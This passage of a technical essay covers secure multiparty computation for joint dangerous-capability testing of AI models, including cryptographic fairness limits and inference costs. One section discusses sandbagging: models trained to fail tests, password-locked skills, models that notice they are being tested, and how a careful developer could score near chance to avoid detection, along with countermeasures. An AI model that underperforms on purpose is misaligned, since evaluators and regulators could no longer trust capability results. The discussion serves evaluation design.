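If A plans to release the model, the firms can run the joint test before release and the identity check afterwards. If A keeps its strongest model for internal use, B and C will have no released model to query, so they would have to inspect A's records or computers, or rely on A's staff to report a substitution.

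### Models that do worse on tests than in use

Even if the committed model is the one in use, it may underperform on the test. The engines in Volkswagen's small diesel cars ran differently during emissions tests, and Fiat's emission controls reportedly switched off after 22 minutes, while the German test lasted 20. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) starts from these cases and proves that, for any finite test of a task with unlimited possible inputs, a model can answer every test question correctly and everything else wrongly. A developer facing a dangerous-capability test would want the reverse, a model that fails the test and succeeds elsewhere.

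To address this, they used MPC to hide the test from the seller and the model from the buyer, as in the joint run. They demonstrated it by running a loan-pricing model of 32 small decision trees on customer data. The run took 15.4 seconds on three servers, under the assumption that at most one was corrupted. They also proposed releasing only a noisy pass or fail, so that a buyer could reuse the test. In theory, a test of *n* questions could then assess roughly *n*² models, even if sellers adapted their models to earlier results.

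The guarantee requires a very large test. To separate models 10 percentage points above the threshold from models 10 points below it with 90% confidence, their theorem gives

*n* = (2/ε²) × ln(8/δ) ≈ 135,200 × 44.4 ≈ 6 million questions

where ε = 0.05/13 and δ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ limit what the results may reveal about the questions. This is a worst-case bound, and a smaller test might work well in practice, but three firms with 1,000 questions would still need their limit on runs.

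Hiding the questions stops A from training its model to fail those questions, but A could still train it to fail at the whole subject. That would make the model less useful to customers who are biologists, unless it regained the skill whenever a prompt contained a secret password. The model might also perform below its ability without anyone at A intending it, if it recognised that it was being tested and had learned that high scores have unwelcome consequences. Committing to the weights doesn't help in either case, because the same weights produce both the good and the bad performance.

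Evaluators counter underperformance with elicitation, which means prompting or training a model to perform as well as it can. They usually read the failed answers, work out what went wrong and try again. B and C cannot do this when the answers are secret, so they have to prepare their attempts in advance. They could practise on released models and submit several versions of each prompt, some with worked examples.

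They could also give the model more attempts. If it solves a question 10% of the time, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. But for 1,000 questions with 2,000-token answers, 20 attempts each would raise the workload from 2 million to 40 million tokens. This also works only for questions that are hard to guess, since 20 guesses at a four-option multiple-choice question would nearly always include the right answer.

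Training inside the protocol would be a stronger form of elicitation. B could supply worked solutions to half of its questions, and the protocol would train a temporary copy of the model on them and test it on the other half. With 500 solutions of 2,000 tokens each, one training pass covers a million tokens and takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading them. The training might well recover a skill that A had trained the model to hide. If A objected that it had taught the model something new, B could have the protocol train a weak public model on the same solutions. If the weak model still failed, the solutions alone would be unlikely to explain the high score of A's model.

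The protocol could also check for signs of deliberate failure. On 1,000 questions with four options, random guessing gives about 250 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 14. A score of 150 would be strong evidence that the model can identify many of the correct answers but gives wrong ones instead. A careful developer would aim for a score of about 250. The protocol could then compare the score with the model's prediction loss on virology papers, since a model that predicts these papers unusually well but scores poorly on the questions may be failing on purpose. I don't think any of these methods would reliably expose a developer that had prepared for them, and testers who could read the answers would have a much better chance.

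### Auditing a test that nobody may read

Buchsbaum and colleagues left open how to make sure that the buyer's test is truthful. Rajore and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, addressed part of this problem in 2024 with TRUCE, an open-source platform for running private benchmarks. Their main concern was contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. They cite a survey which found that researchers had leaked about 4.7 million benchmark samples to closed models simply by testing them. TRUCE offers five arrangements, depending on whom the owners of the model and the test are willing to trust:

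| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Whom the others must trust |
|---|---|---|
| API | The model's owner | The model's owner, not to train on the questions |
| Open weights | The test's owner | The test's owner, to run the test correctly |
| Third party | An outsider who receives the model and the test | The outsider |
| Enclave | A sealed area of a processor, which receives both in encrypted form | The maker of the hardware |
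| MPC | Both owners together | Nobody, as long as both follow the protocol |

Both owners must agree to each evaluation, and the platform then posts the result on a public leaderboard. For Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, a sample of 100 tokens took 0.053 seconds with a third party, 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with MPC. The MPC run transferred about 199,000 gigabytes of data for 5,153 samples, or about 39 gigabytes per sample. Its protocol, EzPC, protects only against semi-honest parties, which may be enough for a leaderboard.

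Rajore and colleagues audit a hidden test by having an auditor pick questions at random and read them. If fewer than 95% of the questions are good, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This check is enough if the test's owner is honest but may have written poor questions. An owner who wants to deceive the auditor could replace the bad questions after learning which ones the auditor had picked. To prevent this, the owner must commit to each question separately before the auditor picks, then open only the chosen commitments.

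A dishonest test owner could also show the auditor a good test and use a bad one in the evaluation. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues would give the model's owner the same commitments and require a zero-knowledge proof that the evaluation used the committed test. Such a proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A joint run that checks its inputs against the commitments would not need a separate proof.

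In the pooled test, B would commit to 1,000 questions, open 100 of them for inspection and use the remaining 900. A has the strongest motive to find faults, but an outside auditor may be a better inspector if the questions are dangerous. If ten of the 1,000 are bad, there is about a 35% chance that none of them is among the 100 opened, but those ten could change the score on the remaining 900 by only about one percentage point.

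Favourable selection is harder to catch. B could query A's released models, see which virology questions they answer well and fill the test with similar ones. Each question would pass inspection, but the score would exaggerate the danger. The auditor might notice an odd mix of topics in the sample. Rajore and colleagues also suggest computing an audit in secret and revealing only its result. The firms could use this method to run B's test on a few public models. If a model that everyone considers harmless scores 80%, a score of 85% for A's model is not alarming.

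## What a protocol can promise when no majority is trusted

Once A, B and C have committed to their inputs, they have to choose which kinds of cheating the protocol should withstand. Protocols that keep A's weights secret from a corrupted majority cannot in general stop that majority from learning the score and withholding it from the other parties. Richard Cleve proved the theorem behind this limit in 1986 for a coin toss, one of the simplest joint results.

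### Four guarantees

Cryptographers call a run with an imaginary trusted third party the ideal world and a run without one the real world. A protocol is secure if a corrupted party can do no more harm in the real world than in the ideal one.

The formal definition starts from everything the corrupted party sees during a real run, together with the honest parties' results. For every way of cheating, there must be a simulator, a program that takes the cheater's place in the ideal world and produces a combination that no feasible computation can distinguish from the real one. The simulator has access only to the corrupted party's own input and result. If it can generate convincing messages from these, the real messages can't have revealed anything else. Because the comparison includes the honest parties' results, the definition also covers wrong and missing scores.

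Even the friend can't prevent false inputs, though in the definition that Moran, Naor and Segev give in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* the friend replaces an invalid input with a default value. The guarantees differ in what else a corrupted party can do:

| Guarantee | What else a corrupted party can do | Number of corrupted parties it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed output delivery | Nothing | Fewer than half |
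| Fairness | Stop the run, but only before learning anything from it | Fewer than half, or more for a few special functions |
| Identifiable abort | See the result and withhold it, but the honest parties then agree on at least one culprit | Any number |
| Security with abort | See the result and withhold it | Any number |

The order of the middle two guarantees, fairness and identifiable abort, is partly a convention, because neither includes the other. A fair protocol need not identify the party that stopped it, while identifiable abort names that party but may not prevent it from learning the score first.

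With an honest majority, the firms can get the stronger guarantees in the table. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* describes the usual method. The firms compute pieces of the score rather than the score itself, and it takes more than half of the pieces to read it. A corrupted minority that stops this computation has too few pieces to learn anything. If it waits until everyone has a piece, the others can finish without it. If the protocol also identifies a cheating firm, the honest firms can expel it and start again. With *t* corrupted parties they need at most *t* + 1 attempts, so three firms with one cheat need at most two. They also need a broadcast channel, which ensures that all of them receive the same announcement. Without one, output delivery can be guaranteed only if fewer than a third of the parties are corrupted, according to *Just How Fair is an Unreactive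 World?* (Raghuraman and Yang, 2023), so three firms could not tolerate even one corrupted party.

Even guaranteed output delivery can't make A take part. If A leaves before entering its weights, the protocol substitutes a default input, and B and C receive a score correctly computed for that default instead of for A's model. The firms should therefore choose a default that produces an unmistakable result, such as "no model entered".

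When A trusts no majority, it has to fall back on the bottom half of the table. Under security with abort, the ideal world works like this:

1. Every party sends its input to the friend. A corrupted party may send a false one.
2. The friend computes the results and gives the corrupted party its own result first.
3. The corrupted party looks at its result and tells the friend either "continue" or "abort".
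4. If the answer is "continue", the friend gives the honest parties their results. If it is "abort", they receive only a notice that the run has ended.

Suppose B is corrupted and the model gets 734 of 1,000 questions right. B sees the score first and can decide, based on its own business interests, whether A and C see it too. B can't change the score and learns nothing else about the weights. In a real run, B may also quit earlier, before it knows anything. The definition guarantees only that B can never do better than it could in these four steps.

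### Cleve's coin toss

Manuel Blum's protocol for tossing a coin by telephone shows the problem on a small scale. A picks a random bit and sends B a commitment to it. B picks a random bit and sends it openly. A then opens the commitment, and the coin is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. A cannot change its bit after seeing B's, but it knows the outcome before B does. If A doesn't like the outcome, it can refuse to open the commitment.

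If B may declare the toss void when A quits, the protocol is secure with abort. A fair toss must give B a result even when A quits, so suppose B then tosses its own coin. If A wants a 0, it opens the commitment whenever the outcome is 0 and quits whenever it is 1. B then gets 0 every time A opens and half the time A quits, which is 75% of the time overall instead of 50%.

It is natural to look for a cleverer protocol with more rounds. In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors are Faulty* (Cleve, 1986), Cleve proved that extra rounds can shrink this bias but never remove it. Take any protocol of *r* rounds, in each of which A sends a message and then B sends one. An honest party must always end up with a bit, so it needs a fallback for every point at which the other might quit:

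- *a*ᵢ is the bit that A outputs if B goes silent from round *i* onwards, and *a*ᵣ₊₁ is A's output if B stays to the end.
- *b*ᵢ is the bit that B outputs if A goes silent after round *i*. So *b*₀ is B's output if A never sends anything, and *b*ᵣ is its output if A stays to the end.

Each party can work out its current fallback just before sending its message for the round. Now line the fallbacks up in the order *b*₀, *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂ and so on up to *b*ᵣ, *a*ᵣ₊₁, and ask how often neighbours agree. The first pair, *b*₀ and *a*₁, comes from two parties that have not heard from each other, so the bits are independent and, if they are unbiased, agree half the time. The last pair must always agree, because both parties stayed to the end and have to hold the same coin. Here are Blum's protocol, which takes two rounds, and an imaginary two-round protocol in which agreement rises evenly:

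| Fallbacks | Agreement in Blum's protocol | Agreement if it rises evenly |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₀ and *a*₁ | 50% | 50% |
| *a*₁ and *b*₁ | 50% | 62.5% |
| *b*₁ and *a*₂ | 50% | 75% |
| *a*₂ and *b*₂ | 100% | 87.5% |
| *b*₂ and *a*₃ | 100% | 100% |

Agreement has to rise by one half over 2*r* steps, so at least one step must be 1/(4*r*) or more. A party can exploit that step by quitting. Suppose the step is from the pair *b*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ to the pair *a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ. A knows *a*ᵢ and is about to send its message for round *i*, which will change B's fallback from *b*ᵢ₋₁ to *b*ᵢ. A has two plans:

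- To push B towards 0, A sends the message if *a*ᵢ is 0 and then quits. If *a*ᵢ is 1, A quits without sending it.
- To push B towards 1, A sends the message if *a*ᵢ is 1 and then quits. If *a*ᵢ is 0, A quits without sending it.

Under the first plan, B outputs 0 with probability

Pr[*a*ᵢ = 0 and *b*ᵢ = 0] + Pr[*a*ᵢ = 1 and *b*ᵢ₋₁ = 0],

and under the second it outputs 1 with probability

Pr[*a*ᵢ = 1 and *b*ᵢ = 1] + Pr[*a*ᵢ = 0 and *b*ᵢ₋₁ = 1].

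The first terms of the two lines add up to the probability that *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ agree. The second terms add up to the probability that *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ₋₁ disagree. Subtracting the ½ that an honest coin would give under each plan leaves

bias of plan 1 + bias of plan 2 = Pr[*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ] − Pr[*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₋₁],

which is exactly the size of the step. At least one plan therefore has a bias of half the step, or 1/(8*r*). If the large step comes from a change in A's fallback instead, B can do the same to A. In Blum's protocol the whole rise of 50 points happens in one step, and each plan gets half of it, which is the 75% found above. In the evenly rising protocol every step is 12.5 points, so somebody can shift the coin by at least 6.25 points.

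Cleve's full proof doesn't assume that *b*₀ is unbiased. It adds an attacker who quits at the start, who succeeds if *b*₀ is biased in one direction, and averages over all 4*r* + 1 attackers. The bound then becomes 1/(8*r* + 2), or 5.6% for two rounds, 1.2% for ten and 0.12% for a hundred. The attacker only runs the honest program and chooses when to stop. This takes no special computing power, so stronger encryption doesn't prevent it.

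Moran and colleagues later found a protocol whose bias is close to 1/(4*r*), so Cleve's bound is nearly exact. Accepting a small bias that shrinks with more rounds is a form of partial fairness. But limiting the bias to 2⁻⁴⁰, a common standard for negligible risk, would require at least 137 billion rounds. At one millisecond per round, a single coin toss would take more than four years.

The proof extends to more than two parties. Cleve splits the parties into two equal or nearly equal groups and treats each as one player, which is possible because corrupted parties may coordinate in private. One of the groups can then bias the coin of a party in the other. With three firms, the groups are a pair and a single firm. The danger to A is the other two firms colluding, since protocols for an honest majority can withstand a single cheat.

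### From a coin to a score

Two firms cannot fairly compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ, when either firm may be corrupt. If they could, they could also toss a fair coin by each entering a random bit and using the result. If one firm stopped the run, fairness would mean that it had learned nothing, so the other could toss its own coin without bias. Cleve's theorem rules out such a fair coin toss.

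Revealing the score at the end of a joint test has the same problem, because the firms must exchange pieces to read it and the last to send can withhold its piece. No method can always recombine split numbers fairly. If one could, the firms could use an ordinary protocol with abort to create a random bit in pieces, so that neither knew it, and then recombine the bit fairly. That would give them a fair coin, which is impossible.

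A fair way to recombine the shares would also be enough. As Raghuraman and Yang note, fair computation of any function reduces to fair reconstruction of a shared secret. The firms could do the billions of multiplications under security with abort, because nobody learns anything from them, and only the final swap would need to be fair. That is encouraging for anyone designing a remedy, because the swap involves a few short numbers however large the model is.

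### Comparisons that can be fair

Cleve's theorem doesn't cover every function, but Gordon (2010), in *On Fairness in Secure Computation*, suspects that it discouraged people from looking for exceptions. Dov Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell found that two parties can solve Yao's millionaires' problem (determining which of them is richer) with complete fairness if the numbers come from a small range.

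Suppose A and B each have a score in one of five bands and want to know whether A's band is higher. A preliminary run with abort creates a row of five sealed slots for each firm. A's row contains the answer in the slot that matches A's band and blanks everywhere else, and B's row works the same way for B's band. Neither firm can open a slot without the other's help. They then take turns, in order. B helps A open A's first slot, A helps B open B's first slot, and they move on to the second.

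Say A is in band 4 and B is in band 2. B finds the answer, "A is higher", in its second slot and quits before helping A open its third. A has seen only blanks, but it knows that if B has already found the answer, B's band can be at most 2. Since A's own band is 4, A correctly concludes that it is higher. If A quits early instead, B reasons the same way in the other direction, so quitting doesn't keep the answer from the other party.

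If B is in band 5 and quits at the same point, A again concludes that it is higher, this time wrongly. But B hasn't learned the answer either, and it could have misled A in the same way by entering band 2 from the start. Since the ideal world allows false inputs, the protocol still counts as fair.

The number of slots equals the number of possible inputs. A test with 1,001 possible scores would need 1,001 pairs of openings, which is manageable. An input with 64 free bits would need about 18 billion billion. The method also relies on the comparison's table of possible answers having no two rows and two columns that form the pattern of an XOR. Gordon gives fair protocols for some functions that do contain the pattern, for the majority vote of three parties, and for the OR of any number of bits. With an OR, several developers could each enter "yes" or "no" and learn only whether at least one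 of them had crossed a limit.

The protocol can answer "Which model scored higher?" if each firm already knows its own score, but then either firm could enter a false score, which the joint run was meant to prevent. If A's model has to take B's hidden test and B's model has to take A's, neither firm knows a score in advance. The inputs are then the weights and the tests, and there are too many possible models for the protocol to give each one a slot.

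Committing to the inputs keeps the scores honest, but it also means that no protocol can always compare the models fairly. Suppose A has committed to a model that specializes in either genetics or chemistry, and B has committed to a test in one of those subjects. B's own model always scores 50% on A's test. A's model wins if its subject matches B's test and loses otherwise, so the outcome is an XOR with different labels. If a preliminary protocol drew both commitments at random, a method that always compared committed models fairly would produce a fair coin toss, which Cleve's theorem rules out. This argument fails without commitments, because A could enter a model that is good at both subjects and always win.

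As a compromise, the joint run could give each firm its own score privately, with a digital signature, and the firms could then use the slots to compare the signed scores. But A could look at its score and leave before the comparison began. B could also quit at the first slot, and A would then conclude that its own model was more capable, unless A was in the lowest band. On a test of dangerous capabilities, B may want A to believe this. A would have to mark any answer it reached after B quit as unverified, so it would be little better off than after an ordinary abort.

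The problem does not arise when only one party is meant to receive the output. If only A is to receive the score, B can stop the run but learns nothing by doing so, and a corrupted A that takes the score deprives B of nothing B was due. When two rivals are both due a result that depends on their secret models and tests, they can generally get no more than security with abort, possibly with identification of the party that caused the abort.

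### Why privacy rests on unproved assumptions

Giving up the honest majority also weakens the protection of the weights. With an honest majority and private lines between the firms, secret sharing can protect the weights even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. When only two firms take part, or when all but one may be corrupted, such protection is impossible for most functions, including multiplication.

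If two firms compute the product of two secret bits by exchanging messages, at least one firm's messages must contain information about its bit, and the firms can only make that information too hard to extract. Let A have a bit *x* and B a bit *y*, so that the product *xy* is 1 only if both bits are 1. Take any conversation that can occur when both bits are 0. When *y* is 0, the product is 0 whatever *x* is, so to keep *x* secret from B, the same conversation must also be possible with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Likewise, to keep *y* secret from A, it must be possible with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Each firm chooses its messages knowing only its own bit and the conversation so far, so if A could have sent its messages with *x* = 1 and B could have sent its messages with *y* = 1, the conversation can also occur when both bits are 1. A would then wrongly conclude that the product is 0.

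The standard way to multiply A's bit *x* by B's bit *y* is oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two values and a receiver gets only one of them, without the sender learning which. A picks a random bit *s* and offers *s* and *s* XOR *x*. B takes the first if *y* is 0 and the second if *y* is 1. For example, if *x*, *y* and *s* are all 1, A offers 1 and 0, and B takes the 0. A's 1 and B's 0 are the two pieces of the product, since 1 XOR 0 is 1. Neither firm has seen the other's bit. According to Gordon, oblivious transfer is both necessary and sufficient for general secure computation without fairness.

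Every oblivious transfer over an ordinary network relies on some mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If somebody finds a fast solution years later, B could use it to recover the private data in messages from the old run. B received those messages as a participant, so it only has to keep them. Storing the traffic from one pass through the model would be enough to recover the weights. A joint run was supposed to spare A from relying on a rival's promise to delete data, but if the problem were solved, A would be relying on such a promise.

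A later breakthrough could compromise only secrecy. It could not change a score that the firms had already accepted, because a check value only has to resist forgery while the run lasts. The weights of today's frontier model will probably have little commercial value in ten years, but a model that can help build a biological weapon may still be dangerous, and so may the questions that tested for it.

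### The weaknesses found in late 2026

This risk became less hypothetical in November and December 2026, when AI companies announced two sets of results. The first concerns cryptography now in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

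Neither company has named an algorithm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, adds that it is not public whether the findings break the affected systems or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Three days earlier, US agencies had been equally vague, referring to "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

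The National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on 2 December telling operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two large ones. It did not ask them to look for RSA, another widely used system. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), draws a more specific conclusion from this advice, inferring that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The inference is careful, but nobody with access to the findings has confirmed it.

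If it is right, it matters a great deal for joint testing. Many protocols perform about a hundred oblivious transfers with a 256-bit curve and then extend them to billions using operations that need less computation, so an attack on the first hundred would expose everything that depends on them. The same curves protect many of the encrypted links between companies, so an outsider who had recorded every link could decrypt all the pieces and combine them, even if the run had an honest majority. The firms can avoid that by exchanging the keys for their links in person.

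The second set of results concerns lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Many lattice systems rely on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations whose results contain small random errors. To save space and time, designers often use structured versions called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which the equations follow a repeating pattern. On 30 November Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. The cryptographers who reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) give its running time as roughly

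*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each structured block, *k* is the number of blocks, known as the rank, and poly(*k*) is some power of *k*. (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group.)

Scott Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers in the theoretical sense. The attack is still far from practical. CIRG calculates that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two main standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, and nobody has a large quantum computer to run the attack on. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its standards, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic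 was a little more guarded, stating that the result lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

These reassurances apply less directly to joint testing than to ordinary encryption. ML-KEM keeps *n* at 256 and becomes stronger by raising the rank, which slows the new attack sharply. Many MPC protocols use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, and the usual schemes for it rely on Ring-LWE with a rank of 1 and an *n* of several thousand or more. Designers strengthen these schemes by raising *n*, which now helps much less against a quantum attacker. Leaving out constants, doubling *n* from 8,192 to 16,384 raises the logarithm of the attack's running time from 13² = 169 to 14² = 196, an increase of 16%, whereas designers had expected the logarithm to roughly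 double. None of the published assessments estimates how much computation the attack would need against such schemes. The amount may well be enormous there too, but a developer that must protect its weights for decades should want an estimate.

Another line of attack needs no quantum computer. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives a faster attack on some forms of Ring-LWE, initially those in which every secret number is 0 or 1. The attack relies on a theorem from other recent preprints, and the paper expressly does not claim that it is practical. Anthropic reported finding no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

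For the parts of a joint run, the position on 6 December 2026 was as follows:

| Part of the run | What its secrecy usually relies on | What was publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing itself | Only on too few parties pooling their pieces | Unaffected by any advance in mathematics |
| First oblivious transfers | 256-bit elliptic curves | Possibly weakened, according to Valsorda's unconfirmed inference |
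| Links between the firms | Elliptic curves, often combined with ML-KEM | Same doubt about the curves; no practical attack on ML-KEM |
| Homomorphic encryption | Ring-LWE | Quantum attack in theory, at an unpublished cost; no practical attack |
| Replacements based on unstructured lattices | Plain LWE | No improved attack reported by Anthropic |

A developer planning a run now could reduce its exposure with little added overhead. CIRG recommends combining systems with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and Valsorda recommends moving connections to a combination of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM. The firms could likewise base the first hundred or so oblivious transfers on both an elliptic curve and an unstructured lattice. Unstructured lattices are slower and need larger messages, but that hardly matters for a hundred transfers in a run that needs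 billions. Replacing homomorphic encryption would add more overhead, because protocols use it to reduce traffic, and the alternatives based on oblivious transfer usually send far more data.

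## Running a frontier model inside the protocol: time, data traffic and money

If a developer will not rely on a majority of its rivals being honest, the main burden is extra computing. No published system has run a frontier model under MPC, so any estimate has to extrapolate from much smaller models. On the assumptions given later in this section, reading a hidden text of a million tokens with a large model would cost millions of dollars. Writing long answers to 1,000 questions would cost around a billion dollars, and the agent tasks would take centuries.

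### Multiplying split numbers

The firms in the averaging example could add split numbers without exchanging messages. To multiply them, most protocols use a trick that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Before the run, the firms prepare a Beaver triple, two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. Each firm holds only a piece of each number, so nobody knows the numbers themselves.

Suppose firms A and B want to multiply *x* = 7, a weight in A's model, by *y* = 12, a number derived from B's question. They again keep only the last three digits, and their triple is 5, 9 and 45.

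| | Value | Piece held by A | Piece held by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 7 | 310 | 697 |
| *y* | 12 | 845 | 167 |
| *a* | 5 | 622 | 383 |
| *b* | 9 | 154 | 855 |
| *c* = *ab* | 45 | 918 | 127 |

1. Each firm subtracts its piece of *a* from its piece of *x* and announces the result. A announces 688 and B announces 314, which gives *d* = *x* − *a* = 2.
2. They do the same with *y* and *b*. A announces 691 and B announces 312, which gives *e* = *y* − *b* = 3.
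3. Since *xy* = (*a* + *d*)(*b* + *e*) = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*, each firm can now work out its own piece of the product. A gets 918 + 2 × 154 + 3 × 622 + 6 = 3,098, which counts as 98. B leaves out the final 6 and gets 127 + 2 × 855 + 3 × 383 = 2,986, which counts as 986.

The two pieces add up to 1,084, which counts as 84, or 7 × 12. B has seen that *x* − *a* is 2, but *a* could have been any number, so B learns nothing about the weight. If the firms reused *a* to hide a second weight, B could work out the difference between the weights from the two announcements, so the firms need fresh random numbers each time.

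Triples don't depend on the model or the questions, so the firms can make them in advance, in what cryptographers call the offline phase. They can use oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption for this, but both are slow. A trusted dealer, an outsider who picks the random numbers and hands out the pieces, can make the triples much faster. But the dealer knows *a*, and anyone who also learns *d* can add the two and get the weight. If the dealer secretly worked with B, B could therefore get A's whole model.

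### One layer of a language model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of similar layers. Llama 2 7B, the 7-billion-weight model from the earlier leaderboard example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Within a layer, an attention step multiplies the list by several matrices of weights, compares the result with every earlier token, and mixes in information from the tokens that match best. A feed-forward step then multiplies the list by a larger matrix, applies a curved function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix. The layer also rescales the list before each step to keep the numbers in a reasonable range.

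Matrix multiplications contain nearly all of the arithmetic, but the firms can do them with little traffic. A single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes 16.8 million multiplications per token. If each multiplication used a separate triple, every firm would have to send 268 megabytes per token. With a triple made of whole matrices, the firms can announce the disguised weights once and reuse them, because the weights don't change. Each new token needs a new disguise, but the firms announce only the 4,096 disguised numbers in its list, or 33 kilobytes. The offline phase still has to produce the matching products, so some of the work is moved there rather than eliminated.

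Nonlinear steps are harder because they depend on the size of a number, and one piece of a number says nothing about its size. Even to find out whether a split number is negative, the firms have to work through its bits and carry digits from one to the next, with more messages at every stage. One of the most expensive nonlinear steps is softmax, which turns attention scores *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on into weights that add up to 1:

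softmax(*z*ᵢ) = e^(*z*ᵢ − *m*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ − *m*), where *m* is the largest score.

The firms first compare the scores in a knockout tournament to find the largest, *m*. They then approximate each exponential using multiplications. For e⁻¹, they can square 1 − 1/256 eight times, which gives 0.3672 instead of 0.3679. They can add the results without exchanging data, but dividing by the sum takes several more multiplications.

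Llama 2 7B has 32 attention units per layer, so with 1,000 earlier tokens it needs about a million exponentials and a million comparisons for each new token. *Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, describes a protocol that compares two 32-bit numbers with 760 bits of traffic. At that rate, finding the largest scores alone would take about 97 megabytes per token, while each firm sends about 6 megabytes for all the weight matrices.

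Researchers have therefore concentrated on the nonlinear steps. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* describes a method that handles the few unusually large values in language models separately. The remaining values fall in a narrower range, so the protocol can use simpler approximations, which make softmax more than five times as fast.

### Tags that catch false numbers

Beaver's method assumes that both firms announce the right numbers. SPDZ, a widely used family of protocols that can withstand any number of malicious parties, enforces this with the check values mentioned earlier, called tags. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) notes that SPDZ provides only security with abort.

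At the start, the firms jointly generate a secret key that none of them knows. The tag of a number is the number times the key, and the firms hold both the key and the tag in pieces. For example, suppose the key is 37, the score is 180, and only remainders after division by 997 are kept. Then 37 × 180 = 6,660, which leaves a tag of 678. If a cheating firm changes the score to 190, the correct tag becomes 51. The firm would have to add 10 times the key to the old tag, and it can only guess that amount.

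To check an announced number, each firm multiplies it by its piece of the key and subtracts the result from its piece of the tag. Every firm commits to its answer before any firm reveals one. The answers add up to 0 if the number is right, and to 627 if somebody has announced 190. The firms can check millions of numbers at once by combining them with random multipliers, as long as they finish the check before they open the score.

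The method needs an adjustment on ordinary computers, which keep remainders after division by a power of two, because a cheat could too easily guess the correct tag. In the earlier three-digit arithmetic, for example, adding 500 to a number would change its correct tag by 500 if the key is odd and leave it unchanged if the key is even, so a guess would succeed half the time. Protocols avoid this by adding extra bits to every value, as De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*. With 64-bit numbers and 64 extra bits, a firm's pieces of one weight and its tag take up 32 bytes, so a model with 405 billion weights would fill 13 terabytes at each firm.

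Tags slow the run itself only moderately. In one member of the SPDZ family they took up about 30% of the running time, and *CompactTag* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to 2% by checking compressed versions of the matrices. Those figures exclude the offline phase, in which the firms must make triples that carry tags and then use up some of them to test the others.

De Viti and colleagues timed 25 protocols on basic tasks such as comparing and multiplying, and found that protocols that tolerate a malicious majority can run out of network capacity unless the work is mostly arithmetic. That is a bad sign for language models, which need many comparisons. One of the best shortcuts for comparisons, an efficient way of turning pieces of a number into pieces of its bits, works only with a form of secret sharing that relies on an honest majority.

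### What researchers have measured

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models and similar networks privately. The largest ordinary model run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. Of the 62 systems, 55 protect only against semi-honest parties and four protect against malicious ones. The level of protection in the other three is unclear.

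These are the main measurements that Das and colleagues use for their projections. All four systems assume semi-honest parties:

| System | Weights | Parties | Time per token | Data per token | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | Three, with an honest majority | 164 s | 2.1 GB | 20 Gbps local network |
| SIGMA (2024) | 7 billion | Two, with a trusted dealer | 23 s, online phase only | 12 GB, plus 255 GB from the dealer | GPUs |
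| SIGMA (2024) | 13 billion | Two, with a trusted dealer | 38 s, online phase only | 19 GB, plus 419 GB from the dealer | GPUs |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | Two | 832 s | 5.6 GB | CPUs |
| NEXUS (2025) | about 8 billion | Two | 52 s in a batch of 32, about 28 minutes alone | Not listed | Four A100 GPUs |

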